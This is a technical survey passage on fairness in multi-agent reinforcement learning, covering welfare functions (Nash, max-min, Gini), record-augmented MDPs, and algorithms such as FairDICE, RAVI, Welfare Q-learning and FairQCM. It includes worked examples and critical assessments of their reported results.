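Suppose $W$ is concave and differentiable. Let $\mathbf{v}^*$ be the best attainable value vector and $\mathbf{v}$ any other. Since the attainable set is convex, the planner can move a small distance from $\mathbf{v}^*$ towards $\mathbf{v}$. Welfare cannot rise along the way, so its slope in that direction is at most zero:

$$\nabla W(\mathbf{v}^*) \cdot (\mathbf{v} - \mathbf{v}^*) \le 0.$$

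Write $w_i$ for the $i$-th entry of the gradient $\nabla W(\mathbf{v}^*)$, which is the rate at which welfare rises with person $i$'s total. The inequality then says that $\sum_i w_i v_i \le \sum_i w_i v_i^*$, so the best policy for $W$ also maximizes a weighted sum. A weighted sum has an ordinary Bellman equation:

$$V_w(s) = \max_a \left\{ \sum_i w_i\, r_i(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V_w(s') \right\}.$$

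The multiplier on each state's flow constraint measures how much an extra visit to that state would add to welfare. These multipliers solve the same equation in every state that the best policy visits.

The converse also holds. Because $W$ is concave, it never rises above its tangent plane at $\mathbf{v}^*$, so if $\mathbf{v}^*$ maximizes the weighted sum with weights $\nabla W(\mathbf{v}^*)$, no attainable vector has higher welfare. A policy is therefore optimal exactly when it maximizes the weighted sum whose weights are the gradient of $W$ at the policy's own value vector.

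For Nash welfare in logarithmic form, the weights are $w_i = 1/v_i^*$, so people with lower totals get more weight. The weighted sum is then $n$ at $\mathbf{v}^*$, and $\sum_i v_i / v_i^* \le n$ for every other attainable vector. When utilities are non-negative, no single term can exceed $n$, so the Nash-optimal policy gives each person at least $1/n$ of the most that any policy could give them. Mandal and Gan prove this bound for the comparison with the best max-min policy.

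Max-min welfare has no gradient when people tie for the lowest total, and the optimum often lies at such a tie. The weights then come from the multipliers on the constraints $V_i \ge z$. They are non-negative, add up to 1, and can be positive only for people with the lowest total.

### Why the weights are not enough

The weights depend on the starting state. From North, the Nash-optimal totals for the clinic are (22.5, 15), so the weights are in the ratio 2 to 3. From South, the best plan is to move to North and stay there, which gives (18, 18) and equal weights. An operator who used equal weights from North would stay there and get (36, 6), with a geometric mean of 14.7 instead of 18.4.

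The planner also cannot compute the weights without knowing the solution, and guessing and then correcting them may not work. Suppose the clinic starts in North and its operator guesses equal weights. Staying is then best and gives totals of (36, 6). At those totals, person 2 has six times the weight of person 1, so moving South is best. Moving South gives (18, 18) and equal weights again, so the operator returns to the first plan and never reaches (22.5, 15).

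Even the correct weights may not determine the policy. In the two-armed bandit with max-min welfare, the correct weights are one half each. Either arm then gives a weighted reward of 1/2 at every step, so with $\gamma = 0.9$ every policy has a weighted value of 5 and satisfies the Bellman equation. This includes always using arm 1, which gives person 2 nothing. With slightly different weights, such as 0.51 and 0.49, the only policy that maximizes the weighted sum is to use arm 1 forever.

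Such ties always occur when the best policy has to randomize. If an action it used in a state had a lower weighted value than another, dropping that action would raise the weighted sum. In the clinic, weights of 2 and 3 make a day in either town worth 45, so the equation again allows every policy.

### Adjusting the weights while learning

Policy-gradient methods avoid large jumps by changing the policy a little at a time. By the chain rule, if $\theta$ stands for the policy's adjustable parameters,

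$$\nabla_\theta W(\mathbf{V}^{\pi_\theta}) = \sum_i \frac{\partial W}{\partial V_i}\, \nabla_\theta V_i^{\pi_\theta}.$$

The algorithm estimates everyone's current total, computes the weights, takes a small step that improves the weighted sum, and recomputes the weights. With Gini welfare, it only needs to rank people by their current totals to find the weights. An earlier paper by Siddique and others (2020) adapted several deep reinforcement learning algorithms, which use neural networks to represent the policy or its values, to this welfare function.

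In the bandit, suppose the policy uses arm 1 with probability 0.6 and the Gini weights are 2/3 and 1/3. Person 2 is worse off and gets the weight 2/3, so the step lowers the probability of arm 1. As long as the steps shrink, the policy settles near choosing each arm with probability 1/2 instead of alternating between the arms. But welfare need not be concave in $\theta$, even when it is concave in the occupancy measure, so the method can settle on a policy that is not the best one.

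Mandal and Gan obtain guarantees for a planner who does not know the transition probabilities. The planner acts for $T$ episodes of $H$ steps each, with rewards between 0 and 1. Before each episode, it forms the set of transition models consistent with its observations. It then chooses the model from this set and the policy that together give the highest predicted welfare, follows that policy for one episode and adds the new observations to its data. If the optimistic model is wrong, the episode provides data that help correct it.

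Regret is the total welfare the planner loses over all episodes compared with always using the best policy. The table gives Mandal and Gan's bounds for $S$ states, $A$ actions and $n$ people, without constants or logarithmic factors.

| Objective | Regret of the algorithm is at most | Worst-case regret of any algorithm is at least |
|---|---|---|
| Max-min | $H^2 S\sqrt{AT}$ | $\sqrt{HSAT}$ |
| Gini | $H^2 S\sqrt{AT}$ | $\sqrt{HSAT}$ |
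| Nash, as a product | $n H^{n+1} S\sqrt{AT}$ | $n (H/2)^n \sqrt{SAT}$ |

The regret bound grows with the square root of $T$, so four times as many episodes halve the bound on the average loss per episode. Much of the bound's exponential growth in $n$ for Nash welfare comes from the units, because a product of $n$ totals can be as large as $H^n$. As a share of that maximum, the upper bound grows only in proportion to $n$. The optimistic planning step takes polynomial time for max-min and Nash welfare, but exponential time in the number of people for Gini welfare.

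Mandal and Gan's second algorithm treats max-min welfare as a game between a player who chooses the policy and an opponent who chooses the weights. The opponent raises the weights of people whose totals are low, and the first player uses an ordinary learning algorithm on the weighted reward. Any single policy the first player chooses may be unfair, but the average of the policies' occupancy measures approaches the best solution. In the bandit, for instance, the planner can use one arm in half the episodes and the other arm in the rest.

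This averaging overcomes the problem of ties, but the guarantee then applies to people's totals over all episodes together, which is why the regret bound improves to $HS\sqrt{AT}$. That is reasonable if the same people take part throughout, but if each episode affects different people, those in an unfair episode get no compensation later.

### E4: separating exploration from fair policies

Cousins and colleagues' E4 algorithm either takes an action to explore or outputs a complete policy to follow from the current state. Its inputs include a tolerated error $\varepsilon$, a failure probability $\delta$, the largest possible reward $R_{\max}$, and a constant $\lambda$ that limits how sharply welfare can change with people's totals.

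At first, every state is unknown. In an unknown state, the agent takes the action it has tried least often there, until it has enough observations of every action. The state then becomes known, and the agent adds the state's average rewards and transition frequencies to an estimated model. In a known state, the agent checks whether it has a reasonable chance of reaching an unknown state within $T$ steps. If so, it follows the policy most likely to get there. If not, the unknown states hardly matter for planning from that point, so the agent solves the convex program in the estimated model and outputs the resulting policy.

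With probability at least $1-\delta$, every announced policy is within $\varepsilon$ of the best from its starting state, and the number of exploration steps is at most a constant times

$$|\mathcal{S}|^2 |\mathcal{A}| \left(\frac{\lambda R_{\max}\, T}{\varepsilon(1-\gamma)}\right)^{3} \log\frac{|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}|\,n}{\delta},$$

where $|\mathcal{S}|$ and $|\mathcal{A}|$ are the numbers of states and actions, and $T$ grows only logarithmically with $1/\varepsilon$. Halving the tolerated error multiplies the bound by roughly eight, while the number of people enters only through a logarithm. The guarantee holds even if someone chooses a new welfare function at every step, because the estimated model does not depend on $W$. Like the planning result, it covers max-min and Gini welfare but not Nash welfare.

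The bound limits the number of exploration steps, but Cousins and colleagues warn that those steps could still harm some groups more than others. They recommend monitoring and controlling for this.

### FairDICE: learning from recorded decisions

FairDICE learns from a fixed set of recorded decisions, without trying any actions itself. Such data contain little information about policies that differ greatly from past behaviour, so the algorithm penalizes the difference:

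$$\max_{d \ge 0}\; \sum_i u_i(V_i) - \beta\, D(d) \quad\text{subject to the flow constraints.}$$

Each $u_i$ is a strictly concave function, such as the logarithm for Nash welfare. The penalty $D(d)$ takes the ratio of $d(s,a)$ to the frequency of that state and action in the data, applies a strictly convex function to it, and averages the results over the data. It grows as the policy moves away from past behaviour, and $\beta$ sets its strength.

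The algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Update a value estimate $\nu(s)$ for each state and a weight $\mu_i$ for each person. At the solution, $\mu_i$ equals the slope $u_i'(V_i)$, as in the gradient argument.
2. For each recorded action, compute $e(s,a) = \sum_i \mu_i r_i(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\nu(s')] - \nu(s)$, the amount by which the action's weighted value exceeds the estimate for the state.
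3. Convert $e(s,a)/\beta$ into a non-negative importance, which is larger for better actions.
4. Train the policy to imitate the recorded actions in proportion to their importance.

The penalty also removes ties. *FairDICE* illustrates this with a single choice between rewards of (1, 4) and (3, 1). Without the penalty, the best Nash policy takes the first action with probability 0.583, but under the matching weights both actions are worth 2, so every policy maximizes the weighted sum. If the data contain the first action 70% of the time and $\beta = 1$, the penalized welfare problem and the penalized weighted sum have the same unique solution, which takes the first action with probability 0.661. The product of the two expected rewards is 5.01 there, compared with the unpenalized optimum of 5.04.

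In one experiment, an agent moved through a grid of four rooms with three goals, each rewarding a different objective. The data were 300 runs of a policy that chose actions at random. Jain's index, in the last column, measures equality and reaches 1 when all totals are equal.

| Policy | Sum of totals | Sum of logarithms | Jain's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random policy in the data | 0.024 | −16.10 | 0.710 |
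| FairDICE, maximizing the sum | **0.086** | −17.33 | 0.500 |
| FairDICE, maximizing Nash welfare | 0.082 | **−10.77** | **0.996** |

Nash welfare made the totals almost equal and reduced their sum by about 5%. Adema, Galliamov and colleagues (2026) reproduced the results for small discrete problems in *[Re] FairDICE* once the original team sent them the code.

Adema and colleagues could not confirm the results for simulated robots with continuous movements, where *FairDICE* had reported Nash welfare that matched or exceeded that of three baselines, each run with many different preference weights. They found an error in the code that gave every recorded action the same importance, so the program only imitated the data. The error, which the original team confirmed, also explained why changing $\beta$ had seemed to make so little difference.

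With the error corrected, most values of $\beta$ gave worse results than plain imitation. A value near 0.1 often worked, but no rule held across datasets. Adema and colleagues chose the best $\beta$ for each dataset using five training runs and tested it on five others. FairDICE then performed about as well as imitation on most datasets and clearly better on one, a set of expert demonstrations for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. On a hopping robot, it performed about the same as the baselines or worse. Choosing $\beta$ this way also requires trials in the environment, which learning from recorded data is supposed to avoid.

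In a further test with 100 people, FairDICE came close to a fair policy when it learned from random behaviour but failed when the data came from an unfair policy. In a mining game with image inputs, its best Nash score was 4.23, compared with 4.08 for the version that maximized the sum, but each figure is an average of only three runs. The mathematical argument for FairDICE holds up, but on the robot tasks there is little evidence that its welfare weights improve on imitation.

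### One network for many Gini weights

A planner may not know which Gini weights people will choose. Siddique and colleagues, whose paper first appeared in 2025, train one neural network that takes the weights as an input. They show that a Gini-optimal policy always lies in the convex coverage set, which contains the policies that maximize some weighted sum. This is the gradient argument applied to a piecewise-linear welfare function, and it has the same limitation that when the best policy randomizes, it ties with others in the set on the weighted sum.

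The simplest algorithm, F-MDQ, estimates a value vector for each action and picks the next action by the Gini welfare of the reward plus the discounted future value. This resembles the greedy step that oscillated in the bandit, so the theorem about where the best policy lies does not guarantee that F-MDQ finds it. FN-MDQ adds past rewards to the state, and FNS-MDQ also randomizes its actions.

Siddique and colleagues tested the algorithms on managing sea otters and the abalone they eat, gathering three resources on a grid, and advertising seven products. The baselines were PCN, GPI-LS and Envelope, which learn sets of policies without a fairness objective. Over five runs, the new algorithms had the highest Gini welfare in all three problems. The table gives two other measures for the first two problems: hypervolume, which is how much of the space of possible totals the policies cover, and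 the number of policies that no other policy beats for everyone.

| Method | Species: hypervolume (10⁴) | Species: policies | Resources: hypervolume (10⁵) | Resources: policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCN | 1.81 | **19.7** | 11.69 | 6.0 |
| GPI-LS | 2.82 | 12.0 | 7.33 | **43.0** |
| Envelope | 2.35 | 5.6 | 17.51 | 19.8 |
| F-MDQ | 2.22 | 6.6 | 16.92 | 31.3 |
| FN-MDQ | 2.34 | 11.7 | 20.38 | 33.5 |
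| FNS-MDQ | **2.91** | 15.4 | **24.40** | 36.1 |

A baseline found the most policies in both problems, and F-MDQ had a lower hypervolume than Envelope in both. FNS-MDQ's lead over GPI-LS in the species problem is within the reported variation between runs. In the advertising problem, the hypervolumes of all six methods were too close to tell apart. The clearest gains are therefore in Gini welfare, which only the new methods optimize.

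### When everyone is interchangeable

In one class of problems, the planner can ignore the nonlinearity of $W$. *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* studies systems in which each participant has their own state, such as a taxi driver's location, and participants are linked mainly by shared limits, such as the number of waiting passengers. A platform may also have its own state, actions and reward. The objective is the platform's expected total reward plus a constant times the welfare of the participants' expected totals.

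Suppose all participants have the same possible states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities, and that swapping their labels changes neither the starting probabilities nor their effect on the platform. Averaging any policy's occupancy measure over every way of relabelling the participants gives each of them the group's original average expected total and leaves the platform's total unchanged. If $W$ is concave and treats people alike, this cannot lower welfare. If also $W(c,\dots,c) = c$, the new welfare equals that average.

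The planner can therefore maximize the platform's total plus the same constant times the participants' average total. This objective has an ordinary Bellman equation. The policy must also be *permutation-invariant*, meaning that swapping two participants' states swaps their action probabilities. This requirement decides between policies that tie on the objective. In the two-armed bandit, for example, the planner has one unit to give to either person at each step. Every policy that always gives it to someone maximizes the average, but only choosing by a fair coin flip treats the two people alike.

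Symmetry also shrinks the problem, because the planner needs to know only how many participants are in each state, not which ones. Ten machines, each with three possible levels of wear, have 59,049 joint states but only 66 possible sets of counts. For large systems, even these are too many for an exact linear program, so the paper trains a neural network on the proportions of participants in each state.

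The symmetry conditions are demanding. They fail if the planner knows that a particular driver starts in a poor location, because relabelling the drivers then changes the starting probabilities. In that case the planner has to use the general program, with weights that depend on who starts where.

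## Welfare of realized totals: adding the past to the state

The expected welfare of realized totals (ECS) applies $W$ to people's final totals, so the best action can depend on what each person has already received. The original state does not include that information. Adding people's running totals to the state restores an ordinary Bellman equation, but the number of possible states grows exponentially with the number of people.

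### Why the past matters

Peng and colleagues give an example with two people and a welfare function equal to the product of their totals. In some state, the planner can choose between future totals of (1, 1) and (10, 0). Based on future totals alone, the first option is better, with a product of 1 instead of 0. But if person 1 has received nothing so far and person 2 has received 10, the final totals are (1, 11) or (10, 10), and the second option is better, with a product of 100 instead of 11.

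In an example by Fan and colleagues, ignoring the past greatly reduces expected Nash welfare. One of $n$ people, chosen uniformly at random, receives one unit. The process then reaches the same state whoever received it, and the planner must give one unit to everyone except one person. A planner who remembers who was lucky leaves that person out, so everyone ends up with 1 and Nash welfare is 1. A stationary policy leaves out the lucky person only with probability $1/n$. Otherwise someone ends up with nothing and Nash welfare is 0, so its expected Nash welfare is $1/n$. The welfare of expected totals (CES) doesn't reflect this difference, because leaving out a random person also gives everyone an expected total of 1.

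The taxi example from the section on the four criteria has no randomness. The taxi starts in neighbourhood A with three periods left. In each period it either serves a ride where it is, worth 1 to that neighbourhood, or drives empty to the other one. The best totals it can reach are (3, 0) by staying in A, (0, 2) by leaving at once, and (1, 1) by serving a ride, driving across and serving another.

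No weighted sum selects the balanced plan. With weights $w$ and $1-w$, the balanced plan scores 1 and the other two score $3w$ and $2-2w$, the larger of which is never below 1.2. A stationary policy cannot carry out the balanced plan reliably, because the taxi must stay in A in the first period and leave in the second. The best such policy stays or leaves with equal probability whenever the taxi is in A, and completes the plan a quarter of the time.

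### The repaired recursion

Suppose the process lasts $T$ steps. Let $\mathbf{R}$ be the record, which lists each person's discounted total so far, and let $V(s,\mathbf{R},t)$ be the highest expected final welfare from state $s$ with record $\mathbf{R}$ and $t$ steps remaining. When no steps remain, the record is final, so $V(s,\mathbf{R},0) = W(\mathbf{R})$. For $t > 0$, Peng and colleagues prove that

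$$V(s,\mathbf{R},t) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\; V\big(s',\; \mathbf{R} + \gamma^{T-t}\,\mathbf{r}(s,a),\; t-1\big).$$

The proof works backwards from the end. Suppose the values with $t-1$ steps remaining are correct. An action now adds a known amount to the record and leads to each next state with a known probability, so its value is the average of the values that follow, weighted by those probabilities. Like the derivation for one person, this uses the linearity of expectation and the Markov property. But because the record keeps the utilities and the planner applies $W$ only at the end, the proof doesn't have to split welfare into a part for today and a part for later, which is the step that failed for CES.

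The factor $\gamma^{T-t}$ discounts utility received after $T-t$ steps to its value at the start. With three steps and a discount factor of 1/2, the taxi's rides would count for 1, 1/2 and 1/4. If the process has no end date and utilities are between 0 and 1, the planner can stop the calculation at a large $T$, because the later steps add at most $\gamma^T/(1-\gamma)$ to anyone's total.

If utilities are random, the record must include what people actually received, not the average. Peng and colleagues avoid this complication by assuming that the state and action determine utilities.

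The enlarged problem is an ordinary MDP, so some deterministic policy is optimal. The criterion is also dynamically consistent if the planner keeps the record. In the clinic example with max-min welfare, an operator who remembers the first day in North stays in South and achieves a welfare of 18, compared with 14 for the operator who replanned every evening without a record.

For the taxi, the table works through the recursion without discounting, using the product of the two totals as $W$.

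| Steps left | Taxi in | Record | Value of serving a ride | Value of driving across |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | (2, 0) or (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | B | (1, 0) | **1** | 0 |
| 1 | B | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | A | (1, 0) | 0 | **1** |
| 2 | B | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | A | (0, 0) | **1** | 0 |

With two steps left in A and a record of (1, 0), driving across leads to B with the same record, which is worth 1, as the second row shows. Serving another ride leads to A with a record of (2, 0), which is worth 0. Reading the table from the bottom up gives the balanced plan: ride, drive, ride. On a longer shift, the taxi might reach A with two steps left and a record of (0, 1). Staying for two rides would then be worth 2 and driving across 0, so the best action would be to stay instead.

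### Rewarding each change in welfare

The recursion above gives no reward until the end, which makes learning slow. An equivalent version pays the planner for each change in the welfare of the record. If $\mathbf{R}_k$ is the record after $k$ steps, the reward for the next step is

$$\rho_k = W(\mathbf{R}_{k+1}) - W(\mathbf{R}_k).$$

When the planner adds up these rewards, every intermediate term appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum "telescopes":

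$$\sum_{k=0}^{T-1} \rho_k = W(\mathbf{R}_T) - W(\mathbf{0}).$$

The last term is the same for every policy, so maximizing the expected sum is equivalent to maximizing ECS. In *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026) use this argument and call the enlarged problem a welfare-augmented MDP.

The choice of $W$ affects how much feedback the planner gets along the way. With the product, the balanced taxi plan earns successive rewards of 0, 0 and 1. With $\sum_i \log(R_i + 1)$, it earns 0.69, 0 and 0.69, so the first ride brings a reward.

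*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021) rewards an artificial tax planner at each step with the change in social welfare. The planner sets income tax rates in a simulated economy whose workers learn to respond. Workers' utility depends on the money they hold and the total labour they have done so far, so the state of the economy already contains the relevant past. Welfare is a weighted average of utilities in one version of the experiment and the product of equality and productivity in another.

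Their objective also discounts the changes, and then the sum no longer telescopes. If $w_k$ is welfare after $k$ steps and the simulation lasts $H$ steps, rearranging the terms gives

$$w_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{H} \gamma^k (w_k - w_{k-1}) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{H-1} \gamma^k w_k + \gamma^H w_H.$$

The right-hand side is a weighted average of welfare at every date. A simulation in *The AI Economist* lasts 1,000 steps, so if $\gamma$ were 0.99, final welfare would have a weight of only 0.00004. With discounting, a plan with lower final welfare can also score higher. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a plan that raises welfare from 0 to 5 at the first step and keeps it there scores 4.5, while one that raises it to 5.5 at the second step scores 4.46. A government may well care about welfare in every year, but this is a different objective from final welfare.

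To discount people's utilities and still maximize ECS, the planner must discount the utilities as they are added to the record and leave the sum of changes undiscounted. The reward is then $W(\mathbf{R} + \gamma^k \mathbf{r}) - W(\mathbf{R})$. Siddique and colleagues give this version too, and include the current value of $\gamma^k$ in the state. But their neural network's training formula multiplies future changes by $\gamma$ again, so it does not match their theorem when $\gamma < 1$.

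### What the larger state costs

If each person can gain 0 or 1 at every step, 100 steps give 101 possible totals per person. That makes 10,201 possible records for two people and about 10.5 billion for five, and the planner needs a value for each record in every state. Discounting can increase the number of totals, because the order of gains then affects the sum. With a discount factor of 1/2, every sequence of zeros and ones produces a different total, so 20 steps allow about a million totals for one person.

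For some welfare functions, the planner can keep a slightly smaller record of the past. Max-min and Gini welfare rise by $c$ when everyone's total rises by $c$, so the planner only needs to record the gaps between people's totals. For two people, this is one number instead of two.

Fan and colleagues prove that the difficulty is partly unavoidable for Nash welfare. Their proof starts from the problem of allocating indivisible items among people who value them differently. The items become the states of an MDP, visited one after another, and the planner's action in each state is to choose who gets that item. A policy with high Nash welfare is then the same as an allocation with high Nash welfare.

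Earlier work had shown that finding such a division is *APX-hard*: for some fixed factor greater than 1, no polynomial-time algorithm can always come within that factor of the best result unless P = NP. Finding the best policy is therefore also APX-hard, even though nothing in this MDP is random. The problem is easier under CES, because a planner who may randomize can in effect split an item.

The difficulty arises even when two people agree on the value of every item. The product of their totals is largest when the totals are as close as possible, so the planner has to divide the item values into two groups with nearly equal sums. Finding the best split exactly is a classic hard problem, but rounding the values makes it much easier.

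### Reward-aware value iteration

Peng and colleagues' algorithm, reward-aware value iteration (RAVI), rounds every person's total down to a multiple of a grid width $\alpha$ after each step and runs the recursion on the rounded totals.

The error is easy to bound if $W$ never falls when someone's total rises. Each rounding takes less than $\alpha$ from each person's total, so after $T$ steps the record of $n$ people understates their combined total by less than $nT\alpha$. Suppose $W$ changes by less than $\varepsilon$ whenever the changes in people's totals add up to less than $\delta$. With

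$$\alpha = \frac{\delta}{nT},$$

rounding then lowers the final welfare of any policy by less than $\varepsilon$. RAVI finds the best policy for the rounded problem, where the truly best policy scores within $\varepsilon$ of its real value. Since rounding never overstates welfare, RAVI's policy is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best in the real problem.

Each person's total has about $T/\alpha$ possible values, so with $|\mathcal{S}|$ states and $|\mathcal{A}|$ actions, each round of the recursion takes about

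$$|\mathcal{S}|^2\, |\mathcal{A}| \left(\frac{T}{\alpha}\right)^n = |\mathcal{S}|^2\, |\mathcal{A}| \left(\frac{nT^2}{\delta}\right)^n$$

operations. The cost is exponential in the number of people but not in the number of states. A search through every possible history would take time exponential in $T$.

The guarantee still requires a very fine grid. For $\sum_i \log(R_i + 1)$, $\delta$ can equal $\varepsilon$. With two people, 100 steps and an error of 0.1, the grid width is 0.0005, which gives 40 billion possible records. Peng and colleagues used a width of 1 in their experiments. They also ran the calculations for different records in parallel on a graphics processor, which made the program about 560 times faster.

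In their main test, a taxi serves several queues of passengers on a 15-by-15 grid for 100 steps, and each queue counts as one person. The baselines include policies that switch between the best routes for single queues, a policy that maximizes an equally weighted sum, and Fan and colleagues' Welfare Q-learning. The table gives averages over ten runs.

| Welfare function | Queues | RAVI | Best baseline | Equally weighted sum |
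|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 2 | **7.56** | 6.41 | 0 |
| Nash | 3 | **5.00** | 3.46 | 0 |
| Nash | 5 | **2.31** | 1.18 | 0 |
| Max-min | 2 | 3.00 | **4.07** | 0 |
| Max-min | 3 | 2.00 | **2.03** | 0 |
| Max-min | 5 | **1.70** | 0 | 0 |

RAVI has a clear advantage on Nash welfare. Its loss on max-min welfare with two queues is odd, because an exact recursion cannot lose on its own objective. In the same setting, RAVI scored 5.279 on the power mean with $p = -10$, which matches totals of 5 and 6. A policy with a lowest total of 5 therefore seems to have been available, but RAVI did not find it when maximizing the lowest total directly. A grid width of 1 loses nothing when deliveries are whole and undiscounted, so the implementation is a more likely cause than the method.

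The test also leaves out the main reason to keep a record while the policy is running, which is that people may have been lucky or unlucky in ways the planner could not foresee. Nothing in the taxi environment is random, so the planner could work out the whole route in advance and follow it by the clock.

When the planner does not know the transition probabilities, Peng and colleagues combine RAVI with an exploration method based on E3, a classical learning algorithm by Kearns and Singh. The number of actions the combined algorithm must take is polynomial in the numbers of states and available actions but still exponential in the number of people.

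### Welfare Q-learning

Fan and colleagues' Welfare Q-learning avoids the large table. For each state and action, it stores one vector $\mathbf{Q}(s,a)$, which estimates the future totals of all $n$ people. After $k$ steps, the agent uses the record to choose the action that maximizes

$$W\big(\mathbf{R} + \gamma^k\, \mathbf{Q}(s,a)\big).$$

The learning update does not use the record. It finds the action $a^*$ that maximizes $W(\gamma\,\mathbf{Q}(s',a))$ in the next state and moves $\mathbf{Q}(s,a)$ towards $\mathbf{r} + \gamma\,\mathbf{Q}(s',a^*)$. The table therefore estimates what people would get if the agent stopped using the record after this action, but the agent keeps using it.

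Fan and colleagues present a proof that the table converges for any welfare function. The proof relies on the claim that an exact update multiplies the largest difference between two tables by at most $\gamma$. This claim fails when two actions nearly tie in welfare but favour different people. Suppose one table lists (10.1, 1) and (1, 10) for the two actions in the next state, and another lists (10, 1) and (1, 10.1). No entry differs by more than 0.1, but maximizing Nash welfare selects (10.1, 1) from the first table and (1, 10.1) from the second, which differ by 9.1 in each entry.

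In the two-armed bandit, the exact update has no fixed point. Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$ and the table always selects arm 1. The vector is then (10, 0) for arm 1 and (9, 1) for using arm 2 once and then returning to arm 1. Their Nash welfare values are 0 and 3, so the update switches the selection to arm 2. By symmetry, if the table always selects arm 2, the update switches the selection to arm 1. Small learning rates may average out the switching, but the result does not solve the equation that the proof relies on.

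Fan and colleagues note that even when the table converges, the policy may not be optimal. The method is best seen as a rule of thumb that works well in some environments. In their tests, it had the highest average Nash welfare on a taxi task and on a task of gathering gold, gems and swords. The same table used without the record did worse on the taxi task. Learning took longer as the number of people grew.

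The gathering task illustrates why Nash welfare needs no common scale. An agent that maximized a weighted sum mostly neglected swords. When Fan and colleagues raised the value of a sword to 50, that agent collected swords and ignored gems, while the agent that maximized Nash welfare gathered roughly the same mix as before.

### Learning from records that never occurred

A record affects how the planner evaluates outcomes but not how the environment behaves. *FairQCM*, the algorithm introduced in *Remembering to Be Fair*, can therefore learn more from each real step. It calculates what the new record and reward would have been if the agent had started the step with other records, and learns from these imagined experiences as well as the real one. The agent must choose the imagined records before it sees the result of its action, or unusual results could appear too often in its data.

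When the set of records is finite, FairQCM is ordinary Q-learning on the enlarged state. It converges to the optimal values if the agent tries every action in every enlarged state infinitely often and lowers its learning rate suitably. This guarantee is stronger than any available for Welfare Q-learning, but it requires the larger table.

In one test, a shop bakes one doughnut per step and the agent offers it to one of five customers, each of whom is at the counter 80% of the time. Its reward at each step is the sum over customers of $\log(\text{doughnuts so far} + 1)$, or zero if it wastes the doughnut. FairQCM earned more reward than agents that learned only from real experience, including one with a neural network that had to learn what to remember. It also did best in a lending simulation that penalized the difference in the number of loans given to two groups. Both tests reward fairness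 throughout the episode, so they do not measure ECS directly.

### Adding a record to a finished policy

Siddique and colleagues use the enlarged state to adjust a policy that somebody has already trained to maximize the sum of utilities. They leave that policy $\pi$ unchanged and train a second network, QFair, to estimate how much each action will add to the welfare of the record. The adjusted policy is

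$$\pi'(a \mid s,\mathbf{R}) \propto \pi(a \mid s)\, \exp\big(\lambda\, Q(s,\mathbf{R},a)\big).$$

At $\lambda = 0$ this is the original policy, and a larger $\lambda$ puts more weight on fairness. The adjustment cannot introduce an action that the original policy never takes. QFair also estimates future welfare by assuming that all later actions come from the original policy with some random exploration, so it makes one step of improvement rather than finding the best policy for the enlarged problem.

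The paper's stated goal is the welfare of expected totals, and it argues that expected welfare cannot ensure fairness. But its telescoping theorem is about expected welfare, so the theorem supports that goal only when nothing is random.

Siddique and colleagues tested the method with Gini welfare, using three standard learning algorithms in three environments. The tasks were managing sea otters and abalone, harvesting four crops, and collecting three resources in a maze. In the sea otter and abalone task, the adjusted policies produced the most equal populations and the highest minimum populations. The table shows the results for PPO, a widely used algorithm that improves a policy in small steps.

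| Policy | Crops: sum | Crops: lowest total | Maze: sum | Maze: lowest total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, trained for the sum | 700 | 0.01 | 290 | 0.03 |
| The same policy, adjusted | **804** | 0.03 | **296** | 0.22 |
| PPO, trained for Gini welfare | 483 | **52.1** | 280 | **57.1** |

The adjusted policies did better on the sum and reduced inequality somewhat, but they left the worst-off crop or resource with almost nothing. Training for Gini welfare from the start raised the lowest total substantially with PPO. With the other two algorithms, neither approach raised the lowest total above 3 in these environments. Adjustment takes little compute, but here it did not replace training for fairness.

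### How much of the past should count

ECS counts everything people received in the past, and discounting gives the past more weight relative to the present as time passes. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a unit received ten steps ago counts as much as 2.87 units today, so someone who missed a unit then needs 2.87 units now to catch up.

The final totals may also be insufficient to judge fairness. *Remembering to Be Fair* describes two ways to deliver 80,000 vaccine doses to two countries over four months. One sends every dose to country A for two months and then every dose to country B, while the other splits each monthly shipment equally. The totals are the same, but country B waits two months under the first plan. The paper therefore distinguishes *long-term* fairness, which is assessed only at the end, from *periodic* fairness, which is assessed at regular intervals, and *anytime* fairness, which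 is assessed at every step. *Bounded* fairness is assessed whenever some condition holds, such as after every million doses. A planner who checks fairness once a month must add the date to the state as well as a record of past allocations.

Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, argue that the past should fade. In their example, Alice is alone for ten steps and then Bob joins. Suppose the planner hands out one unit per step to whoever has the lower total. With a full record, Bob gets the next ten units and Alice gets nothing, although nobody was treated unfairly while she was alone. Kumar and Yeoh instead multiply the old record by a decay factor $\gamma_p$ before adding new utility:

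$$\mathbf{Z}_t = \gamma_p\, \mathbf{Z}_{t-1} + \mathbf{r}_t.$$

With $\gamma_p = 0.9$, Alice's ten units have shrunk to 6.5 by the time Bob arrives. Bob gets the next five units, and then Alice gets one again.

Decay also limits the size of the record. If nobody can gain more than $u_{\max}$ in one step, no entry exceeds $u_{\max}/(1-\gamma_p)$. On a grid with spacing $u_{\max}$, a full record needs 10,000 levels per person after 10,000 steps, while a record with $\gamma_p = 0.9$ needs 10. The half-life, the time after which a gain counts for half as much, is 6.6 steps at $\gamma_p = 0.9$ and 69 steps at $\gamma_p = 0.99$.

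A planner could also count only the last $m$ steps. The state must then include what happened at each of those steps, so that the planner knows what to drop next. If five customers compete for one doughnut per step, a ten-step window has about 9.8 million possible contents, while a decaying record needs only five numbers.

*Remembering to Be Fair* proves that finite memory is enough exactly when the record takes finitely many values and a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states, can compute it from the history. A window meets this condition if the set of possible utilities is finite. A full record over unlimited time does not meet it, and a decaying record generally doesn't either, because it can take infinitely many values within its bounds. The planner therefore has to round the decaying record.

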